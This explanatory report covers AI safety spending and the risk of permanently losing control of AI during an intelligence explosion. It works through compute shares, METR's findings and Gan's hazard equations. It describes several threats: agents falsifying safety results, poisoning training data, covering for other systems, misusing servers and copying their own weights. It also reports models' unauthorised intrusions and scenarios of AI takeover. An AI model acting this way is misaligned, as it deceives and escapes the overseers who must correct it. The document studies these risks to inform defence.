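# AI safety investment and the risk of losing control during an intelligence explosion

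## What a control failure during an intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so that capability rises faster and faster. Nobody has yet observed a complete one. Several AI companies are working towards the automation that could start one, and many researchers fear that people would lose control of the systems in the process. The size of that danger depends partly on safety investment, which is the money, staff and computing power ("compute") devoted to making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Safety investment competes for resources, especially chips, with capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. A developer's safety share is the fraction of its compute that goes to safety research.

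### The feedback loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with explicit defeaters, which are conditions that would stop its conclusion from coming true.

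Good started from a machine better than people at everything, but the present version of the argument needs only AI systems that are good at AI research. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as running it. A company that had just trained an automated researcher could therefore run many copies at once, day and night, to work on the next model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes from there and calls both speculative. AI systems might improve the algorithms that produce them, or they might keep the same learning method and get better at generating their own training data.

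Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the loop as an equation:

speed of capability growth = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here F is the capability of the best model, K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets ε to one half, so quadrupling the compute doubles research speed. The term φ(F) is the research productivity of a model of capability F. It rises as F rises, which creates the loop.

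Gan applies the equation to the takeoff period, the months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would take a year and a half at full speed. Gan assumes that compute grows eightfold and φ tenfold over that time. By the end, research would be a little under three times as fast from compute growth alone, and about 28 times as fast with the loop added. The inputs are assumptions and forecasters' judgments, but the comparison shows how much of an explosion would have to come from the models themselves.

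The loop could also fizzle if AI progress depends mainly on more chips, because data centres take time to build and faster research would not help much. Hastings-Woodhouse answers, correctly, that better algorithms can raise performance on the same hardware, but this does not show how long such improvements would continue. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but a slower ramp is more likely. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, 53 percent gave at least even odds to such a loop making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, though this, like Christiano's view, is opinion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

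### How far AI has automated AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, contains the most direct public measure. It grades the company's research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" the work. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work had reached AL5.

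The 26 percent figure rests on a weaker method than its precision suggests. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic lists the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to judge AI's work among the difficulties.

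A share of tasks is also a poor guide to speed. A researcher whose code takes an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment to finish. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it warned that this number is very uncertain.

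The doubling is uncertain. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. However, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

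Most of the speed-up still comes from people who work with AI assistants. METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capability index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). OpenAI said in an early September update on its efforts to automate research that it was "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. If METR's attribution is right, the loop already exists at Anthropic in a weak form. A doubling in the pace at which one company's models improve is far less than the tenfold speed-up in all technology that the 2023 survey asked about.

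### Losing control for a while, and for good

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A control failure occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they do not stop it in time. If people can no longer reverse the failure, it is a permanent loss of control.

Suppose a pet rabbit gets out of its hutch and eats the neighbour's lettuces before its owner catches it. The owner failed to control the rabbit, but can return it to the hutch and mend the latch. If instead several rabbits get out and breed across the countryside for a year before anyone notices, no owner can collect them any more. The latch was equally loose in both cases, but the second escape went on for longer and the rabbits could multiply out of reach.

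OpenAI's models broke into the startup Hugging Face in 2026, but OpenAI could still pause the training of its models afterwards, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The break-in was therefore a limited failure rather than a complete loss of control.

Misalignment can exist without a control failure, because a misaligned system under close watch may never get the chance to do anything its operators have not approved. Control can also fail when a system with roughly the right goals exceeds its permissions because someone configured it badly. Clymer and colleagues add that a rogue employee could use a company's own AI agents for a dangerous purpose.

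An intelligence explosion would make control failures harder to catch because AI agents would be doing much of the safety work. A misaligned agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment, plant dangerous material in the next model's training data, or fail to report bad behaviour by the systems it is supposed to grade. It could also use the company's servers for unapproved research. Clymer and colleagues drew up this list of threats to prepare for after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and they do not claim to have seen a company suffer all of them. They also describe an "adaptation lag", in which capability changes so quickly that developers and governments are still preparing for the last model when the next one arrives. In a reply to METR reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder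 of Anthropic, similarly said that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow.

### Hazard

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It helps in comparing a fast path with a slow one because it takes account of time. The catastrophe Gan considers is a permanent loss of control.

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability that the catastrophe happens during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard applies only while the catastrophe has not yet happened.

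The correction is negligible at low levels of risk but large at high ones. The AI Futures Project uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff period as its worked example, a judgment that no data could currently confirm. This probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. If safety research halved the hazard throughout, the probability would fall to 50 percent, and a second halving would bring it to about 29 percent. Each halving of the hazard cuts the probability by less than half, though the cut gets closer to half as the hazard falls.

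Gan borrows a distinction between two sources of hazard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is danger that builds up with each month a system of a given capability is in use, because the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because a stronger model has properties nobody has seen before.

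The distinction between state and step hazard matters for pacing, the deliberate slowing of the development of more capable AI systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that state hazard is 0.005 a month and the whole climb through the takeoff period carries a step hazard of 0.20. Over 18 months the cumulative hazard is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, which gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If the same climb takes 36 months, step hazard stays at 0.20 but state hazard doubles to 0.18, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 32 percent. If developers use the additional time for safety research that halves both hazards throughout, the chance drops to 17 percent. In this simple setting, a slower climb makes people safer only if developers use the extra months to reduce the hazards, which requires safety investment.

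### From investment to harm

Safety investment produces safety knowledge, which lowers the chance of a control failure. If a failure does occur, the harm depends on how far it spreads. Cutting safety investment can affect each of these steps.

Safety knowledge is the accumulated results of safety research, measured by how much they lower hazard. Gan treats it as a stock because a method for inspecting today's model may still help with next year's. On this view, if a developer skips a month of research, the results are missing for every later model as well. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers hazard. When safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which is called spillover, part of the safety budget speeds up the growth in capability that it is meant to make safe.

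Safety research reduces the chance of a control failure only if developers apply it by running the tests, building the monitors and paying people to read what the monitors flag. A developer that protected its research team from cuts but lost the engineers who put the results into practice could publish excellent papers while its chance of failure rose.

How far a control failure spreads depends heavily on security. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The model could also copy its own weights and run itself elsewhere if it gets access to an outside server. Clymer and colleagues think that defending weights against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. Even if cutting that work doesn't make a first failure more likely, it may turn a failure that staff could have contained into one they can't.

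How much harm results also depends on people outside the company. Governments can act only on dangers they know about. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British government institutes tested models before public release but had no way to track those that companies used internally. Cuts to public testing bodies, or to the staff who report to them, would make governments learn of the problem later.

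Small increases in risk at each step compound. If a round of cuts raised both the chance of a failure and the chance that a given failure spreads by half, failures that spread would become 2.25 times as likely. Even that estimate may be too low, because it treats the steps as independent, and automated research connects them. An AI agent that falsifies one safety experiment weakens every test, monitor and security measure that relies on the result. The developer is less likely to find out if it has let go the people who would have repeated the experiment by hand.

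## How much is spent on AI safety, and what a cut looks like

Nobody publishes a full account of safety investment. Developers could report the compute, money or staff they give to safety research, or the research they produce, but most report very little of this. The best available figure covers one input at one company during one week.

### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic calculated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

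Both figures depend on how Anthropic labelled the work. Where a project advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted all of it as capability research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that check users' requests and Claude's answers. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. It probably is, but how far it is too low depends on how much work served both aims equally. If, hypothetically, a tenth of research compute did, splitting it evenly would raise safety's share from 6 percent to 11 percent.

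Large training runs are a likely reason why safety's share of compute is twice as high in AI-driven research as in research overall. They use enormous amounts of compute, most of which would count as capability work outside the AI-driven part. The two percentages also imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of all research compute, since 12 percent of half is 6 percent of the total.

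A one-week sample can mislead because large training runs start and stop. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 research chips and one large training run uses 50. When the run ends and its chips go to paying customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 12 percent without any new safety experiments.

Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators from several organisations check such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

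### Four percent of all compute

The 6 percent overstates Anthropic's safety share, because Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers. The rest of the calculation comes from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US market regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The first three rows below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and part of the split is Tom's Hardware's own estimate. The last row is the row above it multiplied by Anthropic's 6 percent.

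| Use of compute | Cost, first half of 2026 | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | at least 66% |
| Safety research within that | $0.36 billion | about 4% |

The result does not depend much on the exact split. If free access had cost nothing, training and research would have taken 73 percent of the total and safety 4.4 percent.

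The mismatch between the two sources is a bigger problem. The sample week fell just after the half-year that the accounts cover, and "internal use" may include staff who use Claude for jobs unrelated to AI research. The 4 percent figure is too high if there is a lot of such unrelated use, and too low as a measure of all safety work if the classifiers use a lot of compute. The $360 million is also a rough calculation, and Anthropic has not published such a number.

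Safety's share of all compute can also change without anyone making a decision about safety. A year earlier, training, research and internal use took only about half of Anthropic's compute. If safety had received 6 percent of that half, its share of all compute would have been about 3 percent. The rise to 4 percent would then have come entirely from a fall in the share of compute used to serve customers.

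### Money and staff

Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, The Indian Express reports. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The omission is weak evidence that spending is low, because a prospectus is written to sell shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company in the prospectus and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

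Money is probably the least scarce of the three at Anthropic, which held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Chips are harder to get. The company says its customers want more compute than it has, so chips used for safety experiments are unavailable to serve them. Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving, so $360 million of safety compute could have brought in about $2.4 billion if customers had bought it at the same average price. This lost revenue is one reason competing firms may spend too little on safety.

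Compute figures also leave out staff. Business Today notes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, but outsiders can't tell from that total how many work on safety. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers divide their time and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital such as chips. The two measures would work well together, because a compute figure alone would show no cut if a developer dismissed half its safety researchers and gave each of the others twice as many chips.

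People appear to review very little of the work AI agents do, judging by figures Anthropic has published. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform. Its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. Fifty may be enough if the automated checks rank the transcripts well, but if they rank them badly, the reviewers will read the wrong ones.

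Public and charitable budgets are smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in its 2024 budget. Open Philanthropy, a major charitable funder of the field now called Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to give about $40 million to technical safety research over five months. These figures are older than Anthropic's, and the budgets may have changed. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost about $710 million a year, roughly eight times the British institute's budget.

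### What the laboratories publish

Publications are the only output that anyone can count across several companies and years. Lennart Finke counted them in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave each title to a language model and asked how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time. That share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is due mainly to its output around 2023.

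This conclusion is shaky. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over the years, that alone could produce the decline. The sample is also small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year, so miscategorizing three posts from one year would shift that year's share by more than 17 percentage points.

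A more serious weakness for all three companies, noted by another commenter, is that laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could use it. The published record therefore leaves out most of the work that safety should be compared with. DeepMind also publishes a great deal of other science, which has the opposite effect of making its safety share look small. Finke himself says the study accurately measures something whose connection to what he wanted to know is doubtful. Weighting papers by their number of authors would, he says, be an improvement, but it would still leave out the unpublished research.

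### Deciding what counts as safety work

Each of these figures depends on what counts as safety work, and reasonable people disagree about that. For example, one common training method trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Someone who classifies projects by purpose might count it as safety work, while someone who classifies them by effect would have to count it as both safety and other work.

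Less technical work can also serve both safety and commercial purposes. Guarding a model's weights keeps them away from criminals, but it also protects a trade secret. A monitor that catches misbehaving agents makes them safer to use, which lets the company run more of them. A developer could therefore report a larger safety share by relabelling work it was already doing.

Other people would count far less work as safety. One commenter on Finke's study argued that nothing the companies call safety work could prevent human extinction, so the world would lose nothing of value if they lost all their safety teams. On that view, these companies invest nothing in safety, whatever their accounts show. The argument assumes that the work does not reduce the danger, and counting chips or papers cannot test that assumption.

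Better records would at least make relabelling harder. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, recording the hours it took, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. Each company would then sort its jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company were under strong pressure to mislead. That might be accurate enough to verify a large slowdown, but if the error is a fraction of all compute, it is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

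Their proposal is also designed to measure capability research, so a company could comply by shifting compute to serving customers, without doing any more safety research. In one of their example disclosures, a company without pacing uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research. With pacing, it uses 20 percent for capability research and 51 percent for serving customers.

### Three kinds of cut

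A developer or funder can cut safety work in absolute terms, let it shrink as a share of a growing total, or cut one kind of safety work while another grows.

One clear absolute cut in AI safety funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had provided the money for the FTX Future Fund, a charity that paid for AI safety research among other causes that year. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had planned around the money lost it within days, for reasons unrelated to their work.

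An absolute cut inside a company is harder to detect because outsiders need comparable figures from two dates. Anthropic's July estimate is its first such figure. Reuters reports that the company plans to publish these measures regularly, which would eventually show whether its safety compute is rising or falling.

Safety's share of a company's compute can fall even as spending on safety compute rises. Anthropic's half-yearly spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion. If safety had received 12 percent of it in early 2025 and 6 percent in early 2026, safety compute would still have grown from about $144 million to about $356 million. The company could truthfully announce that it had more than doubled its safety compute, even though safety's share had halved. How much the lower share matters depends on the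 type of work. Tests that staff must repeat for each new model need a budget that grows with the company, while a method that covers every later model does not.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by that date, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. OpenAI's data centre capacity then roughly tripled each year until 2025, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had given the team a fifth of its running chips in 2023 and added none, those chips would have made up less than 7 percent of its capacity a year later and about 2 percent after two years. The share would have fallen more slowly if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered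 but not yet received. Growth has continued since, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

The team does not appear to have received even the fixed amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never came close to giving Superalignment the promised compute and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

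When OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, it also cut one kind of safety work while expanding another. It moved the team's remaining members to other groups and described this as integrating their work more deeply into its research. Meanwhile it was building up Safety Systems, a team that worked largely on the models it was releasing to the public. When the head of that team, Lilian Weng, left in November 2024, she said it had more than 80 people. OpenAI's total safety staff may well have grown over those two years, but the company had lost its dedicated team for the problem that an intelligence explosion would make most urgent.

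Spending on product safeguards tends to grow with sales, because a company that screens customers' requests has more to screen when it has more customers. Research into whether a future model will deceive its developers is not tied to sales in this way. Anthropic's 6 percent figure is therefore more useful without its classifiers. Had they been included, an increase in Claude's use could have raised the safety total even while the company did less research on misalignment.

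When a failure has several causes, more work on one of them does not make up for a cut in work on another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces a set of unauthorised intrusions by the company's models partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security might have kept the models off the internet, but it would not have corrected those faults.

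## How safety research lowers the chance of losing control

The effect of cutting safety research depends on how much danger the research would have removed, which nobody has measured. The available estimates come from mathematical models that combine plausible mechanisms with guesses about their size. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides one developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and tracks the chance of permanently losing control during the takeoff period. Gan mainly asks where extra safety compute should come from. The same equations can be used to calculate the effect of a cut, though the paper does not do this.

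### How safety knowledge builds up

Gan writes S for the stock of safety knowledge, which grows each month by

growth of S = σ × y(s)

Here σ (sigma) is the productivity of safety research, meaning the knowledge that a month of work adds when safety gets its usual share of compute. The safety share is s, and y(s) is a multiplier that speeds up or slows down learning when the share changes. Gan sets the usual share, s₀, at 5 percent, and assumes

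y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/s₀)

The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff find out by studying models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of safety compute, because each extra chip adds less than the one before. At the usual share, y equals 1. If the developer quadruples its safety compute, the second half doubles and y rises to 1.5. If it ends dedicated safety compute, the second half disappears and learning continues at half speed.

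Gan measures knowledge by how far it lowers hazard, so a stock of S multiplies hazard by e^(−S), and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan uses a value of 0.086 for σ, the amount that ordinary safety research adds to S each month. A month of that research therefore removes about 8 percent of all later hazard, and about eight months of it remove half.

### From knowledge to a probability

Hazard at any moment is

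hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Before safety knowledge reduces them, h(F) is the monthly state hazard of a model with capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by dF/dt, the rate at which capability rises, gives the step hazard per month. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion. As before, a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

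In Gan's reference case, half of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The 5 percent is an assumption, though close to the figure of roughly 4 percent calculated above for Anthropic. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the second half of the capability range. Because AI systems speed up the research, the developer crosses that half in the last three months of an 18-month period.

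In the companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan puts the monthly hazard at 0.0047 when the takeoff period begins and at 1.20 just before it ends. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that time would be 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70 percent. Without any safety knowledge, the final hazard would be 5.6 a month, so eighteen months of safety research at the usual share cut it to a little over a fifth of that level.

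### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main risk figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. Under one proposal, the government would cap each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. To show how a cap might work, the group imagined assessors estimating that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover during that time. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

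Other people's estimates are lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Some of the gap is expected, because only the 75 percent figure assumes a fast takeoff. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also reports the main results at 25 percent.

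Gan applies the 75 percent risk to a developer that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Gan cites in support of the figure, gives it for a takeoff period with almost no safety effort. If 75 percent is instead the risk for a developer with no dedicated safety compute, Gan's equations imply a risk of about 50 percent at the 5 percent share.

The estimate of how productive safety research is has an even weaker basis. The AI Futures Project gave no figure for it, but its imaginary assessors thought a cap on risk would lower the chance of losing control from 75 percent to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan uses this to estimate research productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would have the same effect.

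During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share while capability and total compute stand still. The early models are not very dangerous, so the extra year adds only about 0.018 to cumulative hazard. Development then follows its original course, but with 12 more months of safety knowledge, which multiplies the original cumulative hazard of 1.386 by e^(−12σ). A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, so

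1.386 × e^(−12σ) + 0.018 = 0.511

which gives σ = 0.086.

This fit probably overstates the effect of research. Gan attributes the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent to a year's additional knowledge, but the AI Futures Project expected its cap to work partly by pushing companies to withdraw misbehaving models, choose safer designs and pay for close monitoring. Some of these measures would also use safety staff and compute, so a developer that cut its safety budget might lose them too, but unlike research results, they would not protect every later model.

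### What a cut would do

Suppose a developer cuts the share of its compute that goes to safety research at the start of the takeoff period and gives the freed chips to customers. Capability research keeps its half of compute, so each capability level arrives on its original date and only safety knowledge changes. If the chips went to capability research instead, capabilities would also advance faster, which is a separate effect.

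Write t₀(F) for the month in which capability reaches F. By then the developer in the reference case has σ × t₀(F) of safety knowledge. With a different safety share it has y times as much, so the hazard at that level is e^(σt₀(F)(1−y)) times what it would have been. Gan spreads the reference hazard over capability levels as a₀e^(cF), where a₀ is about 0.381 and c about 2.197. The new cumulative hazard is therefore

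H = ∫₀¹ a₀e^(cF) × e^(σt₀(F)(1−y)) dF

The integral adds up the hazard at every capability level from 0 to 1. Gan's formula for the dates, with the reference values put in, is

t₀(F) = 17.31 × ln[1 + 2.032 × (1 − 10^(−F))]

The division between state and step hazard makes no difference to this calculation, because the cut raises both by the same factor.

If a developer halves its safety share from 5 to 2.5 percent, the multiplier y falls to 0.854. At the end of month 18, its safety knowledge is 1.32 instead of 1.55, and hazard is about 25 percent higher than it would have been. At month 6, hazard is 8 percent higher, because the shortfall has had less time to grow. Cumulative hazard over the whole period rises by 22 percent, close to the month-18 figure, because most of the danger comes late.

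The table shows the results for several safety shares at three starting levels of risk. The starting levels are assumptions, and the other figures are calculated from Gan's equations.

| Safety share | Speed of learning (y) | Cumulative hazard, compared with reference | Risk if reference is 75% | Risk if reference is 25% | Risk if reference is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.98 times | 94% | 43% | 19% |
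| 2.5% | 0.85 | 1.22 times | 82% | 30% | 12% |
| 5% (reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.76 times | 65% | 20% | 8% |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 0.62 times | 58% | 16% | 6% |

Gan's results for the last row also match the table, at 57.7 percent from a 75 percent reference and 16.3 percent from a 25 percent reference. For the top row, Gan tests a case in which safety research is half as productive as assumed and the developer keeps its usual share, and finds a risk of 93.5 percent. This matches the top row, as it should, because halving productivity slows learning exactly as much as ending dedicated compute does. An outside check is useful here because, as Gan discloses, Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under Gan's direction. Gan then checked the output. The agreement shows that the calculations are correct, but it doesn't test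 the assumptions behind them.

The hazard column is more informative than the risk columns because it doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a reader who finds 75 percent absurd can still use it. On Gan's other assumptions, ending dedicated safety compute nearly doubles cumulative hazard. That would raise a 10 percent risk to 19 percent, or a 75 percent risk to 94 percent.

The result is also fairly sensitive to the judgment behind σ, which is how far a 12-month pause would lower the risk. If the pause would lower it only to 50 percent, Gan's fit gives a σ of 0.060, and ending dedicated safety compute multiplies cumulative hazard by 1.6. If the pause would lower it to 30 percent, σ is 0.117 and the multiplier is 2.5. The reader quoted earlier who thought the companies' safety work was useless was in effect setting σ to zero, in which case cutting safety compute would not change the hazard.

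### Cuts that happen gradually, or only for a while

A developer's safety share can also shrink if it adds no safety chips while the rest of its compute grows, as could have happened under OpenAI's pledge to Superalignment. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months and so grows eightfold over the takeoff period. A fixed set of safety chips would fall from 5 percent of the total to about 0.6 percent. Under the scenario's equations, that decline raises the risk from 75 to about 83 percent, slightly more than halving the share on the first day would.

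That result rests on the debatable assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount. A developer with eight times as many safety chips therefore learns no faster if its other compute has also grown eightfold. One defense of this assumption is that larger models take more compute to study. Gan also tests a version in which the half of learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of total compute. In that version, a constant 5 percent share lowers the risk to 59 percent, and freezing the number of safety chips raises it back to 75 percent. The freeze therefore does more damage in the second version, even though safety research loses no compute in absolute terms.

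The timing of safety research also matters. The risk rises to about 83 percent if the developer cuts all dedicated safety compute for only the first six months, and to about 81 percent if it does so for only the last six. The company is smaller early on, so the early cut frees only a quarter as much compute, yet it raises the risk slightly more. This is because the developer goes through the dangerous final three months without the knowledge it would have gained in the first six, whereas a late cut leaves that knowledge in place.

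Gan also finds that safety compute lowers the risk of losing control more when it is used early. With a constant 14.8 percent of compute in safety, the risk is 57.7 percent. A plan that takes the same amount of service away from customers, but starts with over a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability range, lowers the risk to 51.0 percent. On these assumptions, a developer that expects to "catch up on safety" once its models become dangerous would give up the safety work that reduces risk most for the same loss of service.

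Better research tools could weaken the case for starting early. According to the Gan companion paper, the best time to begin a year of extra safety work would move from the start to about month nine if late models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge had faded by the end. The tripling alone would leave the best time at the start, and the fading alone would move it only to month two.

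### Diminishing returns

The learning that depends on compute grows with the square root of safety compute, so a quarter of the usual compute still produces half of that learning. A developer could therefore cut three quarters of its safety compute and lose only a quarter of its total learning, since only half of the total normally depends on compute.

Spending more compute on safety research brings diminishing returns. Raising its share from 5 percent to 100 percent would multiply safety compute by 20 but learning by only 2.74. At a 5 percent share, one additional percentage point of compute lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.093. At 14.8 percent, it lowers the hazard by about 0.033 according to Gan's figures, roughly a third as much. When safety takes about 46 percent of compute, leaving customers only 4 percent, the risk of losing control is still 31 percent.

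Nobody has checked with data whether learning rises with the square root of safety compute. If it rose in direct proportion instead, halving safety's share of compute would raise the risk to 86 percent rather than 82. Real research could follow neither curve, because some experiments need a minimum number of chips and yield nothing with fewer. For a developer near such a minimum, a modest cut could end a line of work.

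Gan's model also treats all safety compute as research. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety work, such as improving monitoring, needs compute while AI models are running. A cut to monitoring would raise hazard immediately, whereas a cut to research in Gan's model does harm gradually. A developer could restore monitoring as soon as it had the chips, but it could not recover the months of learning lost to a research cut.

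### Testing the other assumptions

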